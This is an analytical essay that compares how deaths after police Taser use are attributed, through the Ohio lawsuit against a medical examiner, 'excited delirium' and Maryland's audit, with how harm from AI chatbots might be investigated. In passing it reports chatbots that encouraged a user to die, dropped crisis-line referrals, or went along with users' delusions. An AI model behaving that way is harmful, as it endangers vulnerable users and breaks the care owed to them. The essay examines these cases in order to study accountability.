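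The denominator still needs care. Bleetman and colleagues give the figure of 3,250 but also say police deployed darts more than 26,000 times in the four years to the same date, an average of 6,500 a year. The two figures may count different things. The Home Office's total of 34,741 uses of less-lethal weapons in the latest year is even less suitable, because it includes Tasers that officers never discharged, as well as launchers for plastic bullets.

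Better recording can also distort a trend. Reports rose by 9% in the latest year, which the Home Office attributes partly to more complete records. If deaths stayed the same while officers reported more of their Taser use, the death rate would appear to fall.

The statistics also don't show which type of force caused an injury. If officers handcuff a man, punch him and shock him, a researcher can't tell from the published figures which of the three broke his rib. The IOPC, the police watchdog, publishes deaths separately, in categories such as fatal shootings and deaths in custody. It has no category for Tasers, so a researcher would have to identify deaths involving them from the individual cases.

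### Suicides among a billion users

The World Health Organization's global suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year, gives a rough baseline for chatbot users. Among a billion users, there would be about 90,000 suicides a year, or nearly 250 a day, if chatbots had no effect.

The real figure would depend on users' ages and countries, but a rate of 5 or 15 per 100,000 would still give 50,000 or 150,000 suicides a year. If the average user opened a chatbot every third day, about 80 people a day would die by suicide within 24 hours of using one, purely by coincidence.

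A list of suicides among chatbot users can't show that chatbots increase suicide, however long it gets. A real effect would also be hard to detect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 900 deaths a year, but national suicide rates often change by more than that for other reasons. A 1% reduction, which would save 900 lives a year, would be just as hard to detect.

The number of deaths expected by chance among chatbot users is a baseline for total deaths. It doesn't explain away a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone to die, because the messages are evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death, and the fact that someone used a chatbot and died is not enough to show that.

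OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures considerably.

The 1.2 million figure counts people who expressed distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. At the global suicide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide each week. Even if all of them had confided in ChatGPT that week, they would be only about 1 in 900 of the people it flagged. The percentage would be more useful if it were reported regularly, because a sudden change after an update would be worth investigating.

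### Comparisons that could reveal an effect

To find out whether chatbots change the suicide rate, researchers need to compare groups that differ in their exposure to chatbots but are otherwise alike. Several comparisons are possible, each with its own weakness:

| Comparison | What would suggest harm | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Heavier users do worse than lighter ones | Unhappy people may use chatbots more |
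| Timing | The same person is at higher risk just after long conversations than at other times | People may turn to a chatbot because a crisis has begun |
| Model version | Harm rises when an update arrives and falls when the company withdraws it | Other events at the same time; changes in how the company detects distress |
| Matched non-users | Users do worse than non-users with the same age, health and history | People who avoid chatbots may differ in ways nobody recorded |

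A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, shows why a link between dose and harm can be hard to interpret. They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more. But the researchers had not assigned how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

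Randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a waiting list gives a clearer answer. In another 2025 trial, Dartmouth researchers gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group. This is good evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help, at least in the short term and with staff monitoring the conversations, but weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that nobody supervises.

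Neither trial could measure an effect on suicide. Among 981 people with an average risk, the chance of even one suicide in four weeks is less than 1%.

Model updates offer the most promising comparison for an outcome as rare as suicide, because a company can give a new version to randomly chosen users before everyone else. Random assignment avoids a problem with comparing heavy and light users, which is that people's moods can determine how much they use a chatbot. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides, the company would need to follow about 18 million people on each version for a year. The largest chatbot companies have enough users for this, but they would have to keep the versions separate for much longer than in a normal test and match accounts to death records to learn which users had died.

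## Who rules on the cause

Comparing millions of users can show how often a product harms people, but not whether it killed a particular person. When someone in the United States dies after Taser use, a medical examiner or coroner rules on the cause. That ruling can affect whether anyone is prosecuted. *Accident or Homicide?* (Weiss, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) found that prosecutors brought charges in only two of the 443 deaths in AP's database that officials had ruled accidents. The manufacturer also has an interest in the ruling, because a family can use it in a lawsuit. In 2006 Taser International went to court in Ohio to have its weapon removed from the records of three deaths.

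### Three deaths in Summit County

The fullest account is the Ohio Court of Appeals' ruling in *Taser Internatl. v. Chief Med. Examiner of Summit Cty* (2009). Dennis Hyde, 30, broke into a house in Akron in January 2005 after taking methamphetamine, and cut an artery in his wrist. He told police that he was the devil and that he would kill them. Three officers fired Tasers at him in the basement, and one also pressed a Taser against his back. He kept struggling while they tied his arms and legs, then fell silent as they carried him out. His heart had stopped by the time he reached the paramedics' cot.

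Richard Holcomb, 18, had taken methamphetamine and ecstasy when an officer found him half-naked in a horse pasture that May. He charged at her, and she shocked him four times. He was still breathing and moaning after the last shock. He lost consciousness only after other officers had arrived and handcuffed him, about eight minutes after the first shock.

Mark McCullaugh, 28, was a mentally ill inmate of the county jail. In August 2006 deputies used a Taser and pepper spray on him, shackled him and left him kneeling against his cot with his hands behind his back. He was moaning at 6.45 pm, when a medical worker came to inject him with two drugs. About 25 minutes later he appeared to be dead.

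Lisa Kohler, the county's chief medical examiner, signed the autopsy reports, which two of her deputies had prepared. All three reports classified the death as a homicide but gave the Taser different roles in it. In Hyde's case, the Taser and methamphetamine were both part of the causal chain. In Holcomb's, the Taser was a contributing condition, and in McCullaugh's, it was one of several kinds of restraint that together stopped his breathing.

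| | Kohler's finding | Trial judge's order, 2008 | After the appeal, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde | Homicide; irregular heartbeat from methamphetamine and the Taser | Accident; Taser removed | Same as the order |
| Holcomb | Homicide; irregular heartbeat from drugs, with the Taser contributing | Accident; Taser removed | Same as the order |
| McCullaugh | Homicide; asphyxia from chemical, mechanical and electrical restraint, with a beating | Undetermined; all restraint and the beating removed | Undetermined; Taser removed, the rest restored |

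### The company's suit

In Ohio, a coroner's ruling is the legally accepted cause and manner of death unless a county court, after a hearing, orders the coroner to change it. The statute doesn't specify who may request a hearing. Families had used the statute to collect insurance, and people convicted of killings had used it to challenge the evidence against them. Taser International filed its complaint in November 2006, and the city of Akron joined it over Hyde's death.

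The company had to show that Kohler's findings were more likely wrong than right, and her office made this much easier. It conceded before the trial that none of the men had died from immediate fibrillation, the quickest way for a shock to kill. It also conceded that Kohler had accepted including the Taser in Hyde's record because officers had used it near the time he died. George Sterbenz, who performed Hyde's autopsy, had no opinion "to a reasonable degree of medical certainty" on how the weapon had contributed.

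Dorothy Dean, who examined Holcomb, had never dealt with a death after Taser use and had done no research on the weapon. She testified that 21 seconds of shocks had stopped his breathing, although her report found no evidence of asphyxia and Holcomb had moaned after the last shock. She answered "I can't know" when asked how much the Taser had contributed.

Nine expert witnesses testified for the company. Richard Fogel, a cardiologist, explained that a person whose heart fibrillates loses consciousness within seconds, so a man who is still struggling 15 seconds after a shock can't have died that way. This is a good argument against direct electrocution, but Kohler had already dropped that theory. The experts also rejected her office's other theories, that the shocks had paralysed the breathing muscles, made the blood acidic or frightened the men to death.

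Ted Schneiderman, a retired judge who heard the case without a jury, ruled for the company on 2 May 2008. *Appeals court finds judge errors* (Meyer, 2009) reports that he found "simply no medical, scientific, or electrical evidence" that the Taser had anything to do with the deaths. A month later, the Heston jury in California blamed a prolonged shock for a different man's death, but that jury had heard from a cardiologist who could explain how the shocks had killed him.

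Schneiderman also struck the beating and the other restraints from McCullaugh's record, although he had told both sides to limit their evidence to the Taser. Five deputies were then facing criminal charges over McCullaugh's death. The Plain Dealer story *Ohio Judge Drops Taser from Death Rulings* reported that the county sheriff said the order supported his belief that the deputies had acted appropriately. A different judge later acquitted one deputy of murder, and special prosecutors dropped the charges against the other four.

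In March 2009 the appeals court restored mention of the beating and the other restraints but upheld the rest of the order by two votes to one. It asked only whether Schneiderman had acted unreasonably, so it never decided for itself whether the Taser had contributed, and it tied its conclusion to the "minimal investigation" that Kohler's office had done. McCullaugh's record had to leave the manner of death undetermined, even though it could again describe a beating and asphyxia from restraint, both of which require another person.

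Judge Donna Carr dissented. She thought the company had suffered no injury that entitled it to sue, since the three families' lawsuits against it had already ended in its favour. She wrote that a tool company would not suffer if a medical examiner listed hammer blows as a factor in a death. She also objected that Schneiderman had stopped the medical examiners from explaining parts of their findings, although the law presumed those findings to be correct. The majority replied that Kohler's lawyer had never told the judge what the missing testimony would have been.

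Carr was probably right about the testimony, but her comparison with a hammer is weaker. A pathologist can examine the fracture from a hammer blow, but the punctures from a Taser show only where the darts landed, not what the current did.

### Scientific support

The company's spokesman, Steve Tuttle, said after the ruling that findings on the cause of death "must be supported by facts, medical research and scientific evidence". That is a fair demand when a finding can help send an officer to prison, and Kohler's office did not meet it. Hers was not the only office with this problem. According to a Police Magazine account that reads like the company's own, a medical examiner named Kohr told CBS News in 2004 that a Taser had definitely triggered a man's heart attack, and later admitted under oath that the statement was reckless.

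In *TASER Avoids Liability in Three Deaths by Suing Medical Examiner*, Dannenberg objects to the Ohio ruling because the men died after the shocks. But they also died after taking drugs, losing blood or fighting with police, so the order of events can't establish the cause of death.

A better objection is that the remedy went further than the evidence justified. If Kohler's office couldn't say whether the shocks had contributed to the deaths, the accurate entry was that their role was unknown. Schneiderman instead ordered every reference to the shocks removed, so the amended certificates don't show that there was a dispute. A count of Taser-attributed deaths based on those certificates would include none of the three men.

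The company's alternative explanation also didn't have to meet the standard that Kohler failed. Charles Wetli, a forensic pathologist who testified for the company, said Hyde had died of "methamphetamine-induced excited delirium". He said extreme exertion floods the body with stress hormones, makes the blood acidic and disturbs its potassium, and the heart can then stop as the person calms down. He described part of this as "thought" to happen. So the company's side accepted that acid from a man's muscles could help kill him if he had been struggling, but not if a Taser had made the muscles contract. The company could cite its research finding that a fight produces more acid than a shock, which suggests the shock mattered less but doesn't rule out that it contributed.

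### Did the suit deter other examiners?

Bruce Levy, then Tennessee's chief medical examiner, said that "judges should not be practicing medicine" and that he would never sign a report he disagreed with (Akron Beacon Journal, reprinted in Workers World). The president of the National Association of Medical Examiners, the profession's main US body, called the company's conduct "dangerously close to intimidation". Rick Smith denied any intent to intimidate in a 2007 deposition. He said the company challenged findings it thought were wrong because leaving them in place could affect lawsuits against it and against police.

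The best evidence of deterrence is a survey of 222 medical examiners, published in 2011 by William Oliver, a medical examiner in Tennessee. About 14% said they had changed their findings because of possible litigation, and about 32% said the threat of litigation could affect their future decisions.

Accounts of the survey disagree about whose lawsuits the respondents feared. IOL, a South African news site, reports that the question concerned lawsuits from Taser. Physicians for Human Rights' *“Excited Delirium” and Deaths in Police Custody*, a 2022 report by an American advocacy group, applies the same figures to litigation in general. If the second description is right, some respondents may have been thinking of lawsuits from families, which can push a finding in the opposite direction from Taser's. Either way, the examiners were reporting on themselves, and people are more likely to understate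 than exaggerate how often they give in to pressure.

A company can have influence without suing, because few examiners know much about its product. In slides hosted by NIST, a Taser employee tells medical examiners that a typical examiner will see fewer than one death after Taser use in a career. An examiner with a first case will naturally look for an expert, and the manufacturer employs or funds many experts.

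Ryan Pederson, 43, died in Bismarck, North Dakota, in 2021 after police fired three Tasers at him, one of which connected, and held him face down. Emails obtained by Weiss and colleagues show that while the state's chief medical examiner, Barrie Miller, was deciding how to rule, Michael Brave, a lawyer for the Taser manufacturer Axon, sent her more than a dozen documents. They included papers by company officials that played down the weapon's risks. Four days later, Miller attributed the death to agitation from methamphetamine and to "physical exertion with physical restraint", without mentioning Tasers or officers, and ruled the manner of death undetermined. Brave said that Miller had contacted him and that he only wanted her to have correct information. The emails can't show whether the documents affected her ruling.

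Other material seems less like neutral education. In a 2018 online presentation called "Managing Your Medical Examiner", Mark Kroll, an Axon board member who had testified against Kohler, urged police and prosecutors to "control the narrative" by supplying the dead person's criminal and medical history. He also advised them to find police-friendly experts if the pathologist was hostile.

Pressure from police and politicians may matter more than pressure from the company. In another 2011 survey, 22% of NAME members said that officials had pressured them to change a cause or manner of death. Weiss and colleagues found that, among the deaths in AP's database, state offices ruled about 30% of their cases accidental, while local offices ruling on deaths in their own communities did so in nearly 50% of theirs. The share was even higher for offices that belonged to a law enforcement agency.

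But an office's habits can matter as much as its structure. In two neighbouring California counties where the sheriff is also the coroner, deaths during arrests followed similar patterns, yet Riverside County classified 11 of its 13 deaths as homicides and San Bernardino County classified none of its 12 that way. Even two doctors in one office can disagree. Alex Dold died in Washington state in 2017 after officers shocked him, punched him and left him face down. The pathologist who did the autopsy concluded that his death was a homicide, but the chief medical examiner changed the ruling to accident because he believed the officers had not meant to kill.

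### Excited delirium

The company's experts told the Ohio court that all three men had been in a state of excited delirium. Physicians for Human Rights traces the term to two papers that Wetli himself wrote with David Fishbain, a psychiatrist, in Miami in the 1980s. The first, in 1981, described a man who had swallowed packets of cocaine. The second, in 1985, described seven cocaine users who became frightened and violent and then died suddenly. The paper mentioned only in passing that police or hospital staff had restrained all seven, four of them face down with their hands and feet tied together or linked by a strap.

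At first "excited" seems to have been just an adjective. Doctors distinguish a sluggish form of delirium from an agitated one, and Wetli and Fishbain wrote that the outlook depended on its cause. Wetli later began to treat excited delirium as a cause of death in its own right.

Wetli applied similar reasoning to a series of women found dead in Miami between 1986 and 1988. Most had a little cocaine in their blood, and he proposed that the combination of cocaine and sex had killed them. Then a 14-year-old girl died in similar circumstances with no cocaine in her system. Wetli's superior, Joseph Davis, re-examined the files, found signs of strangulation or smothering in many of the cases, and concluded that all 19 deaths up to that point were homicides. Police came to suspect a serial killer. With both the women and the agitated men, Wetli treated a drug as a sufficient explanation for deaths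 in which another person may have stopped the victim breathing, though his mistake about the women doesn't prove he was wrong about the men.

Taser International helped spread the diagnosis. In 2007 it bought many copies of *Excited Delirium Syndrome*, a book by the pathologist Vincent Di Maio and his wife Theresa, and gave them away, along with other material, at conferences of medical examiners and police chiefs. Di Maio, one of the company's defence experts, testified against Kohler in 2008, although her office had relied on his book in the three Ohio cases. KFF Health News reports that leading proponents of the diagnosis also received company funding for research on holding people face down.

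Physicians for Human Rights campaigns against the diagnosis of excited delirium, and many of the documents it used came from a lawyer who represents families in such cases. But its account of Taser International's role fits the court record, in which Wetli, Di Maio and Kroll all appeared as witnesses for the company.

In 2009, a task force of the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed excited delirium as a diagnosis. A Canadian inquiry under a retired judge had already found that the medical community rejected the term and that people often used it to cover up the real cause of deaths in custody, according to WisContext's *Why Was ‘Excited Delirium’ The Official Cause Of Death*. TASER International sued to have the findings discarded and lost.

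American medical bodies began to reject the diagnosis about a decade later. The American Psychiatric Association did so in 2020 and the American Medical Association in 2021. NAME followed in March 2023, advising its members to find what had caused the delirium and certify that instead, according to Criminal Legal News. The emergency physicians withdrew their support later that year.

A diagnosis of excited delirium can remove a Taser from the record because the diagnosis is based on how the person behaved. Its supposed signs include shouting, undressing, unusual strength, indifference to pain and resistance to police. Officers often fire the weapon because of these behaviors, so most people who die after Taser use will show some of them. If the shock fails to subdue the person, that counts as indifference to pain and strengthens the diagnosis. Wetli made this argument about Hyde. A person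 who goes quiet and dies a few minutes later also fits the diagnosis, because the syndrome is supposed to end that way.

An autopsy can't contradict a diagnosis of excited delirium, because neither the syndrome nor the Taser's current leaves a distinctive mark on the body. Almost nothing that could happen during an arrest would be evidence that the Taser was the cause instead. Once a certifier has written "excited delirium", the death also seems fully explained, even though the agitation and the shock could both have contributed to it.

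The obvious test is whether people in this state die when nobody restrains them, but Physicians for Human Rights found no rigorous research on that question. A 2020 review of published cases found that the risk of death rose with the severity of the restraint, which would be surprising if the syndrome alone caused the deaths. This is not conclusive, because more agitated people may both need more restraint and be closer to death. Rejecting the diagnosis also doesn't show that the Taser killed anyone. Methamphetamine and cocaine can kill on their own, and a certifier can name them as the cause without using the diagnosis.

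### Maryland's audit

Maryland is the only state to have checked systematically how its medical examiners ruled on such deaths. David Fowler, who led the state's medical examiner's office from 2003 to 2019, testified for the defence in 2021 at the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer who killed George Floyd. Fowler said that the manner of Floyd's death was undetermined. More than 450 medical experts then called for a review of deaths in custody during Fowler's tenure, which led to the audit.

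A team of pathologists and behavioural scientists searched 1,313 deaths in custody and chose 87 unexpected deaths that occurred during or soon after restraint (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2025). The team removed the original ruling from each file and anything that revealed the person's race. Twelve outside forensic pathologists then reviewed the cases, three to each, and gave their opinions separately. If the three disagreed about the manner of death, they met to discuss it.

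The reviewers unanimously called 48 of the 87 deaths homicides. The state had ruled only 12 of those 48 deaths homicides. Of the other 36, it had ruled 29 undetermined, five accidental and two natural. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Findings of Independent Audit* (2025) adds five deaths that two of the three reviewers considered homicides, bringing the number of disputed rulings to 41.

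The state's examiners had cited excited or agitated delirium in 42 of the 87 cases and ruled only one of those a homicide. The reviewers classified 25 of those 42 deaths as homicides. In some files, the original examiner had named restraint as a contributing factor without calling the death a homicide. This went against NAME's 2002 advice, which treats a death as unnatural if, without an injury, it would not have happened when it did.

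The audit covered every kind of restraint, so its total is not a count of Taser deaths. Forensic Magazine's *Audit* reports that 12 of the 36 unanimous cases mention police use of Tasers. One of the 12 involved Thomas Campbell, 50, who died in August 2007 after Baltimore police shocked him. The Baltimore Banner notes that the state had ruled his death undetermined, and that it was the fifth in Maryland that year that news reports linked to police Tasers. The reviewers didn't necessarily blame the Taser in these 12 cases, since they could call a death a homicide because of how officers had held the person down.

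The method has limits. The reviewers could usually tell from details such as handcuffs whether police were involved. They also knew more about the dangers of face-down restraint than the original examiners could have, since some of the key research appeared after 2019. NAME declined an invitation to help design the audit, and its own guide says there is often no right or wrong answer when opinions on the manner of death differ. The state's examiners had been less likely to rule a death a homicide if the person was Black or had been restrained by police, but The Baltimore Banner points out that the audit could only find patterns consistent with bias, not prove bias. None of this easily explains why three pathologists, working separately or after discussion, agreed that 36 deaths the state had classified as something else were homicides.

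The governor ordered a review of the disputed cases to see whether any justified a new criminal investigation. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General said in *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (July 2026) that families would have 30 days to respond to each preliminary finding, and that the medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 certificates.

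A new opinion may change little, as the case of Tawon Boyd, 21, shows. He died in 2016, two days after a Baltimore County officer restrained him. The state had called his death an accident, and all three reviewers called it a homicide. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review*, prosecutors decided in September 2026 that there was not enough evidence to reopen the case. That decision leaves "accident" as the official record, but it doesn't contradict the reviewers, because a homicide in the medical sense need not be a crime.

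In Ohio, a manufacturer with nine expert witnesses had three death certificates changed within 18 months of filing suit. The judge there could order Kohler to amend her findings. The Maryland reviewers had no such power, and after 16 months, 12 independent pathologists and the state's attorney general had not changed any certificates. Dold's family wanted the ruling on his death corrected to "homicide" as part of their settlement with the county, which offered them about $1.5 million but refused to change the ruling.

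### Who could investigate harm from AI

No official has the general task of deciding whether an AI system caused a harm. Several people and bodies could do part of it:

| Candidate | Independent of the developer? | Can it demand evidence? | What it can do with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | It already has much of it | Change the model |
| Incident database editors | Yes | No | Publish a record |
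| Medical examiner or coroner | Yes | Often, within limits | Certify a cause of death |
| Court | Yes | Yes, once someone sues | Award damages or order changes |
| Regulator | Usually | Depends on the law | Fine the company or restrict the product |
| Invited evaluator | Partly | Only what the company agrees to | Advise, and publish if the agreement allows it |

The developer will usually give the first account of what caused an incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider that reports a serious incident to investigate it. To protect the evidence, the provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An outside evaluator can check the developer's account, but a company that chooses its evaluators and decides whether to invite them back has some of the influence that a sheriff has over a coroner who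 works for the sheriff's office.

The editors of the AI Incident Database have no such ties, but they don't investigate the allegations they record. They would also be easier to intimidate than Kohler, who had a county prosecutor to defend her. Few small non-profits could afford a four-day trial against a company with nine experts.

Medical examiners already investigate suicides, but an American death certificate has no obvious place to record a chatbot's role, and nothing on it would prompt anyone to ask what a chatbot had told the person who died. For the man whose sister found his last conversation with the chatbot, the certifier would enter the method as the cause of death and suicide as the manner, and might list depression as a contributing condition.

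An inquest in London shows that an official can answer such a question. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017. She had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media, and the platforms' software had recommended some of it to her. In 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He named an illness and a product together, much as Kohler's office did for Hyde. Coroners in England and Wales must also write to organisations that could prevent similar deaths, and those organisations must reply, but coroners can't make them change anything.

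Courts have the strongest powers to obtain evidence. But they hear only cases someone can afford to bring, and a settlement can end a case before any finding, as happened with Character.AI. Summit County also shows that a judge can choose only between the explanations the two sides present, even if one side has prepared poorly.

The most promising model is probably the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and some road accidents. It doesn't regulate the companies involved, so it has no past approvals to defend. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors,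 so the record includes the company's failures as well as the driver's.

Two of the board's rules address problems that Kohler faced. First, manufacturers can supply experts while investigators gather facts but take no part in writing the analysis, so the board can use a company's knowledge without adopting its conclusions. Second, nobody can use the board's finding of probable cause as evidence in a suit for damages. Smith said his company challenged medical examiners because their findings could affect litigation. Keeping the board's finding out of these suits gives a manufacturer less reason to attack the person who made it, but also makes it less useful to bereaved families. The board can recommend changes but not order them.

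A similar body could investigate the most serious AI incidents, such as a death or an agent damaging a hospital's systems, but it couldn't investigate millions of bad chatbot replies one by one. It would also need the power to choose its own cases, because a company that decides when to call in investigators is unlikely to do so when the cause is most in doubt.

### "Misuse" and "AI psychosis"

Labeling an AI incident can also prejudge its cause. "Misuse" is accurate when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam emails, but more doubtful when the user is also the victim. OpenAI used the word about Adam Raine, but the chatbot's safeguards are meant to catch messages about self-harm. If an editor files a suicide only under "misuse", a researcher looking for failed safeguards may never find it. Resisting arrest was used similarly in excited delirium cases, first as a reason for the shock and then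 as an explanation of the death.

Unlike excited delirium, "misuse" can be checked. Someone with the conversation and the company's terms can establish whether the user broke a rule. Even if the user did, the chatbot's replies may still have had an effect.

"AI psychosis" came into wide use in 2025 for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and it has the opposite fault, because it names the product before anyone has shown that the product was responsible. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the heavy use is a symptom. But the term can also help a company, because people who take the illness to be a rare weakness in certain users may pay less attention to what the chatbot wrote to them.

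Filing Suzanne Adams's death under "AI psychosis" would assume that her estate is right to blame ChatGPT, while "psychosis" alone would leave the chatbot out. NAME's advice on delirium suggests a better approach, recording the underlying facts separately from the judgment about cause. An investigator would want to know when her son's delusions began, whether the chatbot agreed with them or questioned them, and whether he became more certain after it replied. Unlike the signs that Wetli saw in Dennis Hyde, the answers could count for or against the chatbot.

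## Who holds the evidence

Suzanne Adams's estate would have to read her son's conversations with ChatGPT to answer such questions. Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats contained no specific discussion of killing her or himself. According to the estate's lawsuit, OpenAI declined to provide the full history. People investigating deaths after Taser use have had the same difficulty for decades, because somebody else held most of the records they needed:

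| Record | Who controls it | What it could settle | What stops outsiders seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon's log | Police agency | When the weapon fired and for how long | Confidentiality rules |
| Body camera video | Police agency | The order of events, and when the person stopped moving | Refusals, blurring and high fees |
| Autopsy report | Medical examiner or coroner | Injuries, disease and drugs | State secrecy laws |
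| Settlement terms | The parties to the lawsuit | Who paid, and how much | Confidentiality clauses |
| Company's database of deaths | Axon | Which deaths the company knows about | The company declined to share it |

### What a weapon's log proves

The log is the closest thing to a measurement of the dose. According to a police policy quoted in *Taser data release*, a British government document, the M26 stored its last 585 activations and the X26 its last 1,500. Only the X26 recorded how long each one lasted. Taser's user manual for a later model, the X26P, describes a log of more than 10,000 records and says the log may help protect officers from claims of excessive force.

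A single quick trigger pull appears in a Taser's log as five seconds, according to a forensic laboratory's instructions (Digital Evidence Section, *Technical Procedure for USB Taser Data Download*, 2019). Logged durations could help check the Heston family's count of 25 shocks in 74 seconds.

A Taser's log entry proves only that the weapon discharged. The log records the trigger pull even if a dart misses or a wire breaks. The Ohio Bureau of Criminal Investigation's *CCU Analysis Report of Taser* (2022) describes how state investigators sparked a weapon as a test, with nobody connected to it, and found the tests in its log.

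Some later models keep a second, more detailed log. According to Taser's manual, the X3's log records whether the darts made contact, along with the voltage, current and resistance of every pulse. An investigator can use it to distinguish pulses that passed through something from those that didn't. It doesn't show how close the darts were to the heart or what the heart did.

The clocks are also unreliable. The weapon in the 2022 report had recorded two five-second trigger pulls since that February but no dates or times, so nobody could tell when they had happened. Another Taser that the Ohio Bureau of Criminal Investigation examined had logged a trigger pull in May 2002, and investigators corrected the date to July 2024. When they test-fired that weapon, its log matched the actual times only to within a few seconds. When several officers fire at one person, as five did at Heston, an error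 of a few seconds in one weapon is enough to hide whether the shocks overlapped.

The first people to read a Taser's log often work for the same agency as the officer who fired it. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *TASER Download Procedures* tells jail staff to download the log after each use and to have a supervisor review irregularities, such as a date that has reset to 1 January 2000. In Britain, the authority investigating an incident can have another police force or an independent body do the download. This seems better when someone has died, since it costs little and removes an obvious reason to distrust the result.

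### What video added

Video can capture much of what a log leaves out, such as how long officers held someone face down after a shock. It can also supply details missing from vague police reports like those Stevens and colleagues encountered. The Associated Press and its partners found video of at least four dozen encounters that had never been published or widely distributed. Dunklin reports that in more than 100 other cases, police withheld key details or witnesses disputed the officer's account, and there was no body camera footage to help clarify what happened.

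The pathologists who re-examined Maryland's restraint deaths had the same problem, because many of the deaths happened before body cameras were common. The Banner, a local news site, reports that they regretted the lack of video and expected footage to be especially important in future cases.

Video is better evidence of what officers did than of what killed someone. Zipes and the manufacturer's experts watched the same police video of a dying man and disagreed about whether his heart had already stopped.

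### Settlements and the company's database

Reuters identified 366 concluded wrongful death suits against governments. Plaintiffs won judgments in 12 and settlements in 220. Reporters could establish the payment in 193 of those 232 cases, for a total of $172 million. The amounts in the other 39 were confidential or unavailable. The manufacturer was a defendant in 128 suits and declined to say which ones it had settled or for how much.

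A settlement is weak evidence that a Taser killed someone, because a city may pay just to avoid a trial. Losing what the lawyers learned before the settlement is a bigger problem. If a case settles before the experts testify, and the parties agree to keep its documents confidential, the next family to sue has to start its research from the beginning.

Company officials have testified that Axon keeps a "database of in-custody deaths proximal to Taser use". "Proximal" suggests that it covers deaths soon after a shock whatever their cause, which would make it far broader than the 24 deaths the company accepted in 2017. It could also serve as the second list needed for capture–recapture. Police forces and their lawyers presumably tell the manufacturer about some deaths that newspapers never report, so matching its names against Reuters's 1,005 would give a rough estimate of how many deaths both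 had missed. The estimate would be too low if the company had found most of its cases in the news.

### Seven thousand requests

Without these records, the Associated Press and its university partners had to assemble the evidence from individual documents. They first asked state agencies for the names of people who had died after encounters with police. Many states didn't track such deaths or wouldn't release the names, so in several states reporters called coroners county by county. Once they had a name, they asked the police, prosecutors and medical examiners for reports and video.

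According to the University of Maryland's *1,000 people died after police encounters involving nonlethal tactics*, more than 160 students filed nearly 7,000 records requests, about seven for every death they eventually documented. The requests produced over 200,000 pages and hundreds of hours of video, and cost more than $39,000 in fees. One Nevada agency estimated that the video of a single death would cost $10,000. Laws in Alabama, Iowa, Nebraska and Pennsylvania kept reporters from establishing whether some deaths met their criteria, and elsewhere floods and fires had destroyed the files.

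Public records laws made this possible, though slow, because government agencies held most of the evidence. Those laws generally don't cover a private company's files, so records requests could not have obtained Axon's database. Most of the evidence about chatbots is also privately held.

### What a chatbot company keeps

A chat log records exposure far better than a Taser's event log, which is comparable to a list of the times a user opened the app. In the invented suicide case, the chat log would contain every message the man sent and every reply, including the point at which the chatbot stopped giving him the crisis line.

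But the log may be deleted. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it, or has already separated it from the user's identity. OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days. If the man had used a temporary chat a week before he died, his sister would have had about three weeks to learn of it, find a lawyer and ask the company to preserve it. She would also have had no reason to look, because his history would not have shown it.

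Courts can suspend deletion rules. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The order covered the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

Companies also hold records that users never see. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a suit alleging that OpenAI's automated system flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, according to the complaint, a human reviewer decided this was a mistake, although the chats named people he was targeting. If that is accurate, the record of that review is better evidence than the chats for establishing what the company knew and when.

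### What courts have ordered

The most important ruling so far came on 3 December 2026, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep the logs sealed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned one of her accounts in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and she then opened another. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing the company.

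OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She also rejected its "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. A later case could end differently, because another company might argue these points better and much of the material in this case had already appeared in the press.

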